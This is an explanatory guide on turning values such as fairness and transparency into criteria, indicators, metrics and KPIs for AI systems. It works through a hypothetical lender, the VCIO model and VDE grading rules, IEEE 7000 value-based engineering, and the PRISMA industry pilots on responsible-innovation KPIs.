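# Choosing KPIs and metrics to track whether intended values are embedded in an AI system

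## What it means to measure a value in an AI system

Measuring a value in an AI system means gathering evidence on whether the system respects or promotes something that people think is worth protecting, such as fairness, transparency or privacy. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) put the number of published AI ethics guidelines at well over a hundred. Nearly all of them name much the same values, but the Group found it unclear how an organisation should act on them. One reason, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, is that guidelines too often describe values in loose language, which different developers may interpret differently.

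An organisation has to measure fairness in an AI system indirectly. It decides what would count as fairness in that system, looks for signs of it and records what it finds. The terms for these steps vary between fields, and some have more than one meaning, so it helps to define them using a single example.

### The lender and the basic terms

A hypothetical lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications, and sends refused applicants a letter with reasons. The lender tests the model on 10,000 applicants, who fall into two groups, A and B. Its management wants evidence that the system is fair and transparent.

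In the case of the letters, management thinks that applicants whom the model turns down should be able to see why. Transparency is a *value* here, meaning something that people hold to be worth protecting or promoting. The word alone leaves much open, since a printout of every parameter in the model would be transparent in some sense but useless to an applicant. A *criterion* is a statement of what would count as fulfilling or violating the value in a given system, for instance that a refused applicant can understand the main reason for the refusal. It is put in words and has no cut-off, unlike the pass mark that "criterion" often means in everyday speech.

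The lender cannot directly observe whether an applicant understands a letter, so it needs an *indicator*, a sign by which to judge whether the system meets the criterion. One candidate is that people who read the letter can name the main reason in their own words. An *observable* is what somebody records for that indicator, in this case each reader's answer and a marker's verdict on it. Values, criteria, indicators and observables are the four levels of the Impact Group's VCIO model. An observable can be a document or a rating as well as a count. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) defines an observable as a quantity, but it grades the documentation of a data set's origin on a scale from a full, structured datasheet to a plain "no".

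A *metric* is a defined procedure that yields a number about a system or process. For the letters, the lender might draw a random sample, give each letter to a reader who does not know the case, ask for the main reason for the decision, compare the answer with the model's actual main reason, and divide the number of right answers by the number of readers. Every step is part of the metric, including the choice of readers. If the lender replaced members of the public with its own loan officers, the figure would probably rise even though the letters had not changed. The *threshold* is the level at which a result counts as acceptable or calls for action, such as the share of right answers below which management would have the letters rewritten.

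The share of right answers is also a *proxy*, a measure used because the thing of interest cannot be measured directly. The readers are not the applicants, and a reader can name a reason without fully understanding it. A readability formula based on word and sentence length is a much less direct proxy. It would cost the lender almost nothing, but a letter in short, plain sentences can still give the wrong reason.

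### KPIs and metrics

A *KPI*, or key performance indicator, is one of the few indicators by which an organisation judges whether it is meeting an important goal. The Tech KPI Working Group's *Developing Key Performance Indicators for Human Rights Programs in the Technology Sector* (2026) distinguishes KPIs from metrics, though many people use the terms interchangeably. The paper, which 13 technology companies drew up with the law firm Steptoe, is about company human rights programmes and covers discrimination by AI as one of the risks. It describes metrics as "yardsticks", or objective, quantifiable measures that track the status of a process, and KPIs as a way to judge whether the organisation is achieving something that matters to it.

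A company may track a metric that belongs to no KPI, or it may make a metric into a KPI. The Working Group's example of the second is the share of employees who receive live training on human rights, which is a KPI if the company regards training 25% of its workforce as a goal in itself. A KPI can also have no metric. The Working Group's example is that the company reviews and updates its human rights policy every year, considering possible changes in its business, its industry and the law. To check this, someone looks for a dated document and judges whether the reviewers considered those changes, and recording the answer as 1 or 0 would add nothing to that judgement.

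For the lender, the average length of a letter is a metric but not a KPI. The share of readers who can name the main reason becomes a KPI if management uses it to judge the whole effort. A yearly review of the letters' wording, to account for changes to the model and the law, would be a KPI without a metric. A metric becomes a KPI when management decides it is important enough, even though the way it is measured stays the same. A company that makes a metric a KPI because the data are available has therefore set a goal, whether or not it meant to.

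### Whether the work was done and whether it worked

The Working Group draws a further line, between robustness and effectiveness, and complains that companies, regulators and campaign groups often blur it. *Robustness* in its sense is thorough, good-faith implementation: did the organisation do the work? *Effectiveness* is whether the work achieved what it was for. Training a quarter of the workforce is a sign of robustness. Whether the employees afterwards understand the human rights policy is a matter of effectiveness, and only some kind of test of their understanding will settle it. (Engineers use "robustness" for something else, the ability of a system to keep working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. The Working Group's word describes a programme of work and not a model.)

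The distinction is harder to keep than to state, as the Working Group's own sample KPI on AI discrimination illustrates. The goal is a system to "identify, mitigate, track, and address discrimination risks" where AI may have consequences for people's rights. The Working Group would count it as a success if the company

- has a process for identifying risks and impacts;
- takes mitigating measures on at least 90% of the data sources where it has found risks, and stops using any source whose risks it cannot reduce below a level it has set;
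- tests and monitors the programme with human oversight;
- deals with at least 90% of the risks that testing brings up in good time, for example within six months.

Most of this list is evidence of work. The last item comes closest to measuring an effect, but a risk that someone has "addressed" may persist. A lender could satisfy every item and still run a model that treats group B unfairly, because no item sets a level for outcomes. The Working Group does set one in its sample KPI for data centres, which includes a test that local people lose less than 15% of their access to resources such as water and power. For AI it chose a programme-wide approach, citing the early state of AI development and oversight. That is a fair reason for caution, but it leaves the company unable to say whether its model treats people fairly, which is what most outsiders would ask.

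The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) has much the same difficulty in its worked example on credit scoring. The value is fairness and the norm is non-discrimination. The requirement is to train on data from diverse groups, conduct bias audits and compute measures such as the disparate impact ratio, which compares groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The validation is continuing analysis of those audits and measures. Validation therefore means examining the measurements that make up most of the requirement, and the example leaves open what result would be good enough. The Forum raises that question itself and answers that validation needs agreement in society.

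Evidence of work still has some use. The AI Ethics Impact Group weighs two ways of judging AI: by requirements on the system itself, and by requirements on the process of designing and introducing it. Judging systems makes comparison and enforcement easier. Judging the process works better where people disagree about what a value requires in a given setting, but on its own it invites what the Group calls "fig leaf behaviour", above all from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The Group wants both kinds of requirement. Evidence of work is also available earlier, since the lender can document its precautions before the model decides any real cases.

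The number of incidents can be a misleading measure of effectiveness. The Working Group advises against using it as an overall KPI, because a sound programme can still suffer a rogue employee or an event outside the company's control. A low count can also mislead. If few refused applicants complain about their letters, they may have understood the letters, or they may have understood too little to see anything to complain about.

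### What "embedded" can mean

A company that claims to have embedded fairness in a model may be talking about its aims, its product or its results. Philosophers of technology distinguish the values designers *intend*, the values a system *embodies* and the values people *realise* when they use it.

Intended values are the easiest to document but the weakest evidence, since designers can sincerely aim for fairness and still build something unfair. Realised values are in one way the strongest evidence, but they have two drawbacks. They become known only once the system is in operation, by which time some applicants have already been harmed. The cause of an outcome may also lie outside the design. For example, one fatal crash in exceptional conditions does not establish that a self-driving car is unsafe. Similarly, if the lender's staff were told to follow the model's approvals and some quietly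 overruled it for applicants in group B, the outcomes would be unfair, but the model might not be the cause.

Embodied values lie between the two. A system embodies a value if its designers built it for that value, if it respects or furthers the value when people use it properly, and if it does so *because* of the design. The last condition rules out luck. If the model gave both groups fair decisions in the test only because that batch of applicants contained no hard cases, it would not embody fairness. Proving that the design caused the result is difficult, and McKinlay and colleagues note that the opacity of many AI systems makes it hard to determine how values have influenced them. The lender can get some evidence by running the model with and without the measures its designers took to make it fair.

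| Sense of "embedded" | What the lender must establish | Evidence on fairness | Evidence on transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | What the designers set out to do | A design brief that names fairness, and a record of the choices made for its sake | A requirement that each letter give the main reason for refusal |
| Embodied | That the system, properly used, respects the value because of its design | Test decisions for groups A and B, with and without the fairness measures | Comparison of letters with the model's actual reasons; tests with readers |
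| Realised | What happens to real applicants | Final decisions, including those that staff overruled, and the outcomes of appeals | What refused applicants understood, and what they were able to do next |

The remedy depends on where the evidence shows a problem. If the model passes its tests but outcomes are still unfair, the lender should look first at how its staff use the model. If the model fails its tests, the designers have to change it, because better instructions to staff will not be enough. Sometimes the problem is an effect that nobody foresaw, and then the list of intended values may need an addition.

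This account's requirement of intention is open to dispute. A recommender system may steadily feed its users one-sided material although nobody designed it to. If embodiment requires intention, the system fails to embody a good value but does not embody a bad one. Some critics find this too lenient and would drop the requirement. Defenders reply that without it a bread knife would embody killing, because people can kill with one. The dispute makes little difference to measurement. If a lender's model disadvantages group B by accident, the lender cannot claim on either view that fairness is embedded, and once the pattern is clear it has a duty to redesign the model.

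The lender should measure more than the model, because a value can also depend on the rest of the system, including the staff, the rules they follow and the software that writes the letters. A test before launch shows only whether the system had the value at that time, because a system that adapts in use can lose a value that its designers successfully built in.

### Transparency as an end or as a means

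The lender's management asked for fairness and transparency together, but the World Economic Forum argues that they are different kinds of thing. It contrasts human values such as justice, privacy and agency with operational attributes such as robustness, transparency and explainability, which concern how a system runs more than the ethics of its effect on people's lives. It also regrets that guidelines tend to mix the two. But the Forum mixes them too when it lists "fairness, transparency and privacy" as core values in the same introduction. The AI Ethics Impact Group, like Hauschke and Hildebrandt, treats transparency as a value alongside privacy.

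Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) hold in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* that transparency is always of something, for some audience and for some purpose. It exists when relevant and understandable information is available and accessible to that audience, and is sufficient for the purpose. On this view, much of its value is instrumental. Someone who knows an algorithm's limits is less likely to be driven by it, knowing what went wrong helps assign blame correctly, and knowledge of the training data may reveal bias. Some philosophers go further and deny that transparency is an ethical principle at all. They see it as a condition that can support other principles or hinder them, as when a disclosure harms someone's privacy.

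The choice of metric depends on why the lender explains its refusals. If the lender owes refused applicants a reason simply as a matter of respect, then testing whether readers can name the reason comes close to measuring what matters. If the letters exist so that applicants can contest mistakes, that test is not enough. The lender would also need to find out whether an applicant with a wrong entry in her file can spot it from the letter and get it corrected. If the purpose is to let a regulator check for unfair treatment of group B, the regulator needs the decisions broken down by group. Even clear letters are nearly useless for this, because no single letter shows how one group fares against the other.

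Whether transparency is valued as a means or for its own sake also affects what the lender may trade away. If transparency serves only to catch errors, an independent reviewer who re-examines every refusal might do the job better than a letter explaining the decision. Someone who thinks applicants are owed an explanation would not accept that swap, even if the reviewer caught every error.

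## Breaking a value down into indicators

The lender's management has named two values and considered why it wants them, but it does not yet have anything a tester could record. The VCIO model is a way to get there in four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group published it in 2020 with sample tables for transparency, justice and accountability, and warned that the samples were not detailed enough to use as they stood. Two years later, Hauschke and Hildebrandt developed it into the first version of VDE SPEC 90012, a standard from the German electrical engineering association VDE, which grades products from A to G on each of five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability.

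### From value to observable

Hauschke and Hildebrandt divide transparency into four criteria: documentation of the data sets, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access for people outside the relevant authorities. They divide fairness into three: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Each criterion has two to seven indicators, written as questions, for a total of 24 across the two values. Each question has up to seven possible answers, called observables, and an assessor picks the one that fits the product.

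Two of the questions bear directly on the lender. One is whether explanations adequately inform the people whom a decision affects, which would cover the refusal letters. The other is whether the developer has metrics for fairness. In shortened form, the answers are:

| Grade | Explanations for affected people | Fairness metrics |
|---|---|---|
| A | Designers used feedback from affected people | Several metrics that fit the fairness definition over the whole life cycle, developed with the target group and marginalised users, and open to the public |
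| B | Designers used feedback from specific affected groups | As for A, but without the public documentation |
| C | Affected people took no part | Several metrics that fit the definition over the whole life cycle |
| D | Explanations suit only one affected group | Several metrics |
| E | (no entry) | One metric |
| F | (no entry) | (no entry) |
| G | Explanations do not suit any particular group | None |

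A lender that wrote its letters carefully but without consulting any applicants would get a C. If it had tested the letters on refused applicants and used what it learned, it could get an A. But the scale has no minimum for how well readers must understand the letters, so even an A does not guarantee that most readers can name the reason for a refusal.

The gap is wider for fairness, where the grade depends on whether the lender has metrics, how it chose them and whether it publishes them, but not on the results. Suppose the lender and a panel of applicants agree on several metrics, including the impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. The lender could get an A even if everyone on the panel found its ratio unacceptable. The AI Ethics Impact Group was stricter in 2020, when its top answer on bias in the training data required the developer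 to ensure certain equalities between groups. In the 2022 fairness tables, the only indicator with numerical levels is the share of renewable energy in the data centres used for development, from at least 99% for the top grade to under 20% for a G. An organisation that wants to know whether its decisions are fair has to add its own indicators.

The OECD's catalogue entry *AI Trust Standard & Label* describes the standard as a spectrum rather than a yes/no checklist. That is true of most indicators, but the one on compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has only two possible answers, "yes" (A) and "no" (G).

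### A new value judgement at every level

An assessor works upwards, from the observables to the value. Hauschke and Hildebrandt, in a passage taken from the 2020 report, argue that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, because "the normative load runs through all four levels" and people have to deliberate afresh at each. Thinking hard about transparency, for example, would not be enough to arrive at the right criteria and then at the right indicators.

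The AI Ethics Impact Group gives the example of a lake whose water everyone agrees should be of good quality. For people who drink from the lake, good quality means clean drinking water, while for people who fish in it, it means water that feeds the fish. Both groups can use the phosphate level as an indicator, but a low level is better for drinking than for the fish. Measuring phosphate more precisely does not settle which level is good.

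The model's history supports the claim. At least seven people worked on both the 2020 report and the 2022 standard, which use the same four levels and much the same values, yet the two trees differ. Environmental sustainability was a separate value in 2020 and became a criterion of fairness in 2022. Participation by affected groups was a separate criterion of justice in 2020, but in the standard it is a condition for the best grades on several fairness questions. Neither version contains an error of logic that would explain the difference.

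The lender faces this kind of choice three times with its letters. It could decide that transparency means a refused applicant understands the main reason, or that an outside expert can inspect the model. If it chooses the applicant's understanding, it could ask readers to name the reason, or it could ask applicants whether the letter was clear, which is cheaper but would give friendlier letters higher scores. And when a reader answers "my credit history" but the actual reason was three recent loan applications, someone has to decide whether to mark that right, and therefore how much an applicant is entitled to know.

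### Who makes the judgements

If nobody else makes these choices, the people who set up the test will. The AI Ethics Impact Group instead calls for all stakeholders to negotiate what each grade should require, with scientific and technical advice. Where values conflict, it wants the regulator to negotiate with those affected and then rank the values for a given kind of use, leaving users free to ask for more than the minimum. It also suggests asking which solution leaves people more room to act later, which helps but will not settle every case. For example, a letter giving the precise reason for refusing a loan might reveal something about a co-applicant's finances. The lender then has to weigh leaving the applicant unable to contest the refusal against making a disclosure the co-applicant cannot take back.

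Hauschke and Hildebrandt give a product an A for its fairness definition only if the developers worked it out with the target group and with marginalised groups, and they set similar conditions for metrics and for trade-offs between fairness and other aims. The standard itself was drafted less inclusively. VDE's rules for this type of document do not require all potential stakeholders to take part. Nine of the 17 experts in the project group came from BASF, Siemens and SAP, and the list includes no consumer organisation or trade union. This is a reason to treat the tables as a draft to discuss with the people a particular system affects, though it does not make the criteria wrong.

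The lender might give applicants from both groups, including some it has refused, a say on the criteria and on how to mark readers' answers, because they know what they need a letter for. Loan officers could advise on which mistakes are common, and data staff on what they can record. Management would make the final decision, since it will have to defend it. The World Economic Forum adds that the organisation should document every step from the value to the final check and open it to scrutiny. Applicants could then see whether their advice had changed anything.

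### From grades to a rating

Once an assessor has picked an answer for every indicator, Hauschke and Hildebrandt combine the indicator grades into a grade for each criterion, and then the criterion grades into a grade for the value. The letters A to G stand for penalty scores from 0 to 6. The assessor averages the scores of a criterion's indicators, rounds the result to a whole number and turns it back into a letter. Halves round up to the worse grade, so an A and a B, which average 0.5, give a B. The assessor may skip certain indicators if they do not apply to the product, and then averages the rest. If a product contains several models or data sets with different grades on an indicator, the worst grade counts.

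Two kinds of indicator can override the average. A *negative anchor* is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. A *positive anchor* is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the whole criterion an A. The assessor checks negative anchors first, and an anchor that doesn't trigger its rule counts as an ordinary indicator.

Suppose a criterion has three indicators, with the grades A, A and G. The average is (0 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 2, which gives a C. But if the indicator with the G was designated a negative anchor before the assessment began, the criterion gets a G, the worst possible grade.

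A value's rating is the average of its criteria ratings, all weighted equally and without anchors. For example, a product might earn an A on three of the four transparency criteria but a G on access, because nobody outside the development team can see the system, its data or its documentation. The average is (6 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2 and gives a C. A buyer who sees only that C cannot tell the product from one with a C on all four criteria. A negative anchor would not prevent this, because it affects only the rating of its own criterion.

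The standard's tables label only one indicator as an anchor, a positive one about data anonymity. The rule for negative anchors therefore has no effect until someone designates one.

### Whether to average at all

The fairness grade shows how much averaging can hide. A lender with a G for fairness during development and an A for its supply chain and ecological record would average 6 / 3 = 2 and get a C. A lender with an A for development and a G for the other two would average 12 / 3 = 4 and get an E. So a firm that took no precautions against discrimination, but bought green electricity and monitored its suppliers, would score two grades better on fairness than one that took every precaution but neglected its suppliers and ecological record.

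The weights are odd too. The criterion for fairness during development has seven indicators, so each makes up one twenty-first of the fairness score before rounding. The supply chain criterion has only two, and a lender that used no outside workers to label its data may skip one of them. The remaining question, about monitoring suppliers, then makes up a third of the fairness score, seven times as much as the question about fairness metrics.

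A more basic problem is that the letters only give an order, and averaging requires known distances between them. The scores make acquiring a first fairness metric (from G to E) worth twice as much as going from one metric to several (from E to D), and nothing in the tables justifies that ratio.

The AI Ethics Impact Group recommended against averaging indicator scores. It compared school marks, where a B in one maths test offsets a D in another, with ratings of water quality, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level. It preferred the water approach, which sets minimum requirements for each grade, because it regarded indicators as necessary conditions that cannot make up for one another. If developers check a system for bias but do nothing about the bias they find, the effect is the same as if they had never checked.

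The Group acknowledged that minimum requirements have a drawback. If one weak indicator holds a product at B, the producer can't improve the label by improving the others, so the Group added a plus for higher-rated indicators. Minimums also allow a trivial indicator to ruin a rating, so the indicators in the tree need to be chosen more carefully. Averaging may do little harm when a company wants to follow its progress on a dozen similar pieces of documentation, but it is much harder to defend when one of the items is whether the model discriminates.

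Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, argue that the right rule for combining criteria into a grade for a value depends on how the system is used. In a fictional case, a robot that searches a site for radiation hazards detects people of colour with a probability of 50% and other people with a probability of 95%. It fails the criterion of fairness during development, and they think it reasonable to fail it on the whole value of justice as a result, since detection may be a matter of life and death. A face-swapping app that works less well when two people's skin tones differ fails the same criterion, but they think the other criteria could be allowed to offset that failure, provided that users can see the low grade.

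They would also let the grade that counts as failure vary. In another example, the robot gets a D for its protection against attacks, which they treat as a failed negative anchor. If the failure stops at the criterion, averaging at the levels above raises the D to a C and then to a B, which becomes the grade for the value of well-being. If the failure carries all the way up, the value gets a D.

A refused loan is rarely a matter of life and death, but the stakes are closer to the robot's than to the app's. Neither the 2020 report nor the 2022 standard merges the values into one overall grade, so good privacy cannot offset poor transparency. Criteria within a single value can also be as unrelated as the treatment of applicants and the recycling of hardware, so the lender would do best to report each criterion separately. If it must have a single grade for a value, it would do best to use the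 grade of the worst criterion.

### An extra level and a different chain

Martin and colleagues' main change to VCIO is to add a level of principles between values and criteria. They define values as desirable states and principles as guides to action. Justice, well-being and understanding are their values, while transparency, privacy and accountability become principles. The value of well-being, for example, leads to the principle of enhancing autonomy, then to the criterion that the system enhances human decision-making, and then to the question of whether it encourages the user to make decisions. To earn an A, the robot has to give its operator all the relevant information without pushing any of the options it suggests.

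The extra level makes it clearer what somebody has to do, and it fits existing AI ethics guidelines, which focus mainly on principles. But if an organisation averages its grades, each new level is another place where averaging can hide a failure, as it hid the D for security.

Martin and colleagues make a more useful suggestion for the lender about cases where people need different things from the same system. The robot's operator must be able to interpret what it detects, while a civilian in the danger zone mainly needs to know what the robot is for. They propose either counting only the lowest grade or writing separate observables for each group. Separate observables would suit the lender better, because a single low grade would not show whether the problem was in the letters to applicants or the records for the regulator.

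The World Economic Forum uses a different chain, from value to norm to requirement to validation. In its healthcare example, the value is patient autonomy, and the norm is to respect patients' choices about treatment. The requirement is a decision-support tool that takes into account the patient's views and, where customary, the family's. The validation is a patient satisfaction survey and a measure of how well the tool supports such decisions.

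The norm roughly corresponds to a criterion in VCIO, and validation covers both indicators and observables. The requirement has no real counterpart in VCIO, since it specifies what to build. The chain is therefore useful during design but less so for assessment, where validation alone has to cover everything from choosing indicators to recording results. In the healthcare example, patients might be satisfied with a tool that gently steered them towards the treatment their doctor preferred. Someone who had to write down separately what respect for a choice means and what would indicate it would be more likely to notice that a satisfaction survey can miss such steering.

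### Starting from a list or from the people affected

An assessor who uses the VDE standard starts with five values that others have chosen. Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, argues against starting from such lists, partly because they are too short. For example, when a user said "I am so sad" in 2017, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. Yandex's Russian assistant replied that no one had said life was fun. Alexa's answer promotes compassion and Yandex's promotes toughness, but the usual lists include neither value.

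Spiekermann also holds that a list primes people to find what is on it. Students in Vienna considered a system for tracking the location of older customers in a fashion shop. One group read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group had no list but talked to customers in the shop, and concluded that the most important value was help, such as quick access to staff. Privacy mattered less to these customers once they got help in return. This is weak evidence against lists and better evidence for talking to people, because meeting the customers could explain the result by itself.

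Her alternative is value-based engineering, which the engineering association IEEE has standardised as IEEE 7000. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote it. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The organisation commits time and money and appoints a "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and engineering. This person guides the work but is not solely in charge of ethics.
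2. The project team and a broad group of stakeholders consider three questions. What good and bad effects would the system have if people used it on a large scale? What would it do to their character in the long run? Which of the team's own principles does it touch? The questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and the team can add another from the local culture.
3. The team groups the answers into core values, each with its "value qualities", the particular forms it takes in this system. It then consults the law and the philosophical literature for qualities that the stakeholders missed.
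4. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. They consider, among other things, whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and what existing ethical guidelines require.
5. The team turns each pair of core value and quality into an "ethical value requirement", which may include a testable threshold. For privacy and informed consent, the requirement might be that users can easily give consent on the basis of information a layperson understands.
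6. The team asks what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and designs a safeguard against each threat. It records the whole chain in a "Value Register", so that anyone can trace a technical feature back to the value behind it.

The procedure identifies many values and potential harms. In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average, and students who examined a telemedicine start-up found 54 ways its platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler, who advocate the method, say it uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. However, identifying more potential harms does not prove that fewer people are harmed.

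The approach also takes a lot of work. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that it changes 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. The telemedicine company started too late, when management had already fixed the purpose of the business and had little desire to change it. The organisation also needs partners who will give it access to their systems, which a lender that buys credit data from an outside agency may not get.

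Defenders of lists can draw much of their reply from Spiekermann's own account. She accepts that stakeholders' views are incomplete, and that people who worry about privacy mention far fewer aspects of it than the GDPR covers. She also lets outside rules correct the ranking. In the fashion shop, customers ranked help above privacy, but law and international agreements reversed the order. (A year later, Spiekermann and Winkler said more cautiously that privacy must at least rank high enough for the system to comply.) Her process therefore still uses lists near the end, where they can override the preferences of the people the team consulted.

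A list also helps identify harms that individuals cannot see, such as a gap between the two groups' approval rates. Applicants might mention speed and courtesy in interviews but not unequal treatment. Buyers can compare products only if someone has assessed them against the same values, and enabling that comparison is one purpose of the VDE standard.

Spiekermann grants that teaching and rigorously implementing the five most common values would be a major step forward. Her objection is strongest when applied to the order of work. The lender's management chose fairness and transparency before anyone had spoken to an applicant. It should first ask applicants what they hope for and fear from the system, without showing them a list, and then use the law and published lists to look for values they didn't mention. If several applicants say that a refusal felt like a judgment of their character,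 the lender has found a value, respect, that it would have missed by considering only fairness and transparency.

### A tree for the lender

For the two values it started with, the lender could settle on this tree:

| Value | Criterion | Indicators | Observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Neither group has a lower chance of approval unless the lender can justify the difference | How the groups' approval rates compare | The decision on each of the 10,000 test applicants, by group |
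| Fairness | Applicants who would repay are no more likely to face refusal in one group than in the other | How often the model refuses creditworthy applicants in each group | Decisions by group for those test applicants whose repayment record the lender knows |
| Transparency | A refused applicant can understand the main reason for the refusal | Readers can name the reason in the letter; the letter gives the model's actual main reason | Each reader's answer and a marker's verdict; a comparison of sampled letters with the model's reasons |
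| Transparency | A refused applicant can find a mistake behind the refusal and get it corrected | Readers can spot a wrong entry with the help of the letter; the lender corrects such entries and decides again | The result for each test letter based on a deliberate error; the date and outcome of each correction request |

The tree has no row for energy use or suppliers. These may matter to the lender, but it can report on them under their own names so that they don't improve its fairness grade. Most of the indicators concern results, unlike those in the VDE tables. The record of correction requests will stay empty until the lender has real applicants, so before launch it has to use the tests with deliberate errors instead.

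A model can meet one of the two fairness criteria and fail the other. If the groups repay at different rates, it may refuse creditworthy applicants equally often in both groups and still approve fewer people in group B. The lender then has to decide whether the difference in repayment justifies the difference in approvals. An applicant in group B might argue that her group repays less reliably because lenders have long charged it higher interest. The lender cannot settle that disagreement with test data, which is a good reason to include people from group B when it writes the first criterion.

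## Checking existing KPIs and published measures first

The lender has four criteria and knows what to record for each, but it does not yet have a full set of metrics. Before designing its own, it should check the KPIs it already uses and then published measures. Either may supply part of what it needs, though some of the existing KPIs may work against the values it wants to embed.

### Why existing KPIs come first

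An existing KPI already has data, someone responsible for the result, and some influence over what staff do. If the lender already logs complaints, an analyst can check within days whether group B complains more often, provided the log records each person's group. A new survey of applicants would need a budget, a questionnaire and a manager willing to take responsibility for the result.

The influence of existing KPIs is also a reason to check whether they conflict with new ones, because staff keep working towards the old KPIs after management adds more. If the lender introduces a fairness KPI but keeps another that fairness makes harder to meet, staff will probably prioritise whichever one their manager asks about every week.

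Much of the practical experience with such reviews comes from PRISMA, an EU-funded project on responsible research and innovation (RRI), which means building public values into a product during its development. The project ran from 2016 to 2019 with eight companies in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and self-driving vehicles. Van de Poel, Asveld and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to do responsible innovation in industry* that the project began by offering companies tools from outside and found this of limited use. Most of the companies already assessed some social or environmental effects of their work, and broadening those assessments was more productive. For example, a maker of cleaning products knew how to assess sustainability but had no experience with privacy, which became an issue once it planned to connect its dosing devices to the internet.

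Delft University of Technology took part in the project, and its online course material *Why, what, and how of KPIs* also suggests starting by reviewing a company's existing KPIs and linking them to ones about responsibility. One business KPI it lists is that marketing will heavily emphasise a project's benefits to society. A company could meet this KPI with advertising alone, so it makes sense to pair it with another from the list, that the design process actively includes values such as privacy and safety.

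Pairing works less well when the business goal and the value conflict. In one PRISMA pilot, a partner's commercial priorities made the products less sustainable than they could have been. The team analysed the products' environmental impact only at the end of development, when it was too late to influence the design. In another pilot, a synthetic biology company had consulted consumer organisations and committed to public transparency. It then met fierce criticism from campaign groups that refused to talk to it, and it struggled to make its products profitable. It switched to a strategy that put profit ahead of consultation and transparency.

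Timing explains part of the conflict. Porcari, Pimponi and colleagues found in *Supporting RRI uptake in industry* that the PRISMA companies generally saw the costs of responsible innovation as immediate, while most benefits, such as a better reputation, would take many months or years. A KPI reviewed quarterly will therefore show the costs long before most of the benefits.

### From 250 indicators to a company's own list

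PRISMA's researchers first collected about 250 indicators from studies of innovation management and from reports for policymakers and EU projects. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 92. Kwee, Yaghmaei and Flipse (2021) explain in *Responsible research and innovation in practice* that 49 of these concern the organisation, including its market, customers and planning, and 43 concern responsible innovation. Some are about the product and others about the process of developing it. The researchers worded each one as a statement that staff could agree or disagree with.

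A company then works through the list in the order that TU Delft's *How to select KPIs* sets out:

1. Staff sort the statements into "yes" (relevant), "maybe" (possibly relevant in the near future) and "no", and discard the last pile.
2. They score each remaining statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), according to how well it describes their company or project.
3. They group the most relevant statements into clusters and name the clusters themselves.
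4. They give each cluster a percentage weight to show how important it is.
5. They use the scores to plan improvements, and score the statements again later to see what has changed.

The course counts a "maybe" as relevant. In the pilot that Kwee and colleagues describe, staff reconsidered the maybes and kept only those they changed to "yes". For companies with little time, the course also offers a "quick-and-dirty method" of picking three or four KPIs for each of three aspects of responsible innovation, about ten in all.

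The clusters need more care than the procedure suggests. The course's example cluster, "Competition", contains the statements that the project has many competitors and that its result will be clearly superior to theirs. A 7 on the first describes a difficult market, while a 7 on the second describes a good product, so their average has no clear meaning.

A more serious limitation is that every score is someone's opinion of their own company's work. The lender's staff might sincerely give a 6 to "we treat both groups fairly" without looking at approval rates. Kwee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding objective data, such as the number of women working on a project.

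### What one company's staff removed

Kwee and colleagues followed a small or medium-sized company that was developing a nanotechnology system to diagnose and treat cancer and diseases of the nervous system. Its managers and team members kept 65 of the 92 indicators. They kept 36 of the 49 organisational ones (73%) and 29 of the 43 on responsible innovation (67%), so at first sight they treated the two kinds much alike. The picture changes when the 43 are broken down by topic:

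| Topic | Indicators offered | Indicators kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3 | 3 |
| Engagement with stakeholders | 10 | 5 |
| Legislation | 3 | 2 |
| Assessment of impacts | 6 | 6 |
| Public and ethical issues | 2 | 0 |
| Responsiveness and adaptive change | 3 | 3 |
| Intellectual property and confidentiality | 3 | 2 |
| Open access | 5 | 3 |
| Environmental sustainability | 4 | 4 |
| Social sustainability | 4 | 1 |

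Kwee and colleagues use "social sustainability" for values such as privacy, safety, health, security and data ownership. The company's own key values included safety, patients' rights, informed consent and data protection. Yet its staff discarded three of the four indicators on social sustainability, a topic the company said it cared about, and both indicators on public and ethical issues, while keeping all five on sales and marketing.

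There may be an innocent explanation. A later version of the list has two statements under public and ethical issues: that the project documents best practice on ethical acceptability, and that the public has historically accepted the use of what the project produces. The second is not much use for a new kind of cancer treatment, and a sensible manager might well drop it. But a poor indicator is a reason to write a better one, and this company was left with none on the topic. Unless staff record why they rejected an indicator, nobody can later tell whether it was badly worded or they just didn't want it.

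The selection also affected the results. Two managers scored the 65 indicators in late 2017. The company then took part in a workshop with the other pilot companies, civil society groups, academics and policymakers. In the first half of 2018, four members of the innovation team scored the indicators again. The median score on responsible innovation fell from 6 to 5. Kwee and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of scores using a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other (U = 2719, z = −1.44). They suggest that performance had not improved or that the first scores were too optimistic.

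They also found that the scores were less spread out after the workshop, and took this as a sign that staff understood the KPIs better. That is possible, but different people did the scoring each time. The four team members may have agreed more than the two managers did, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the workshop had any effect.

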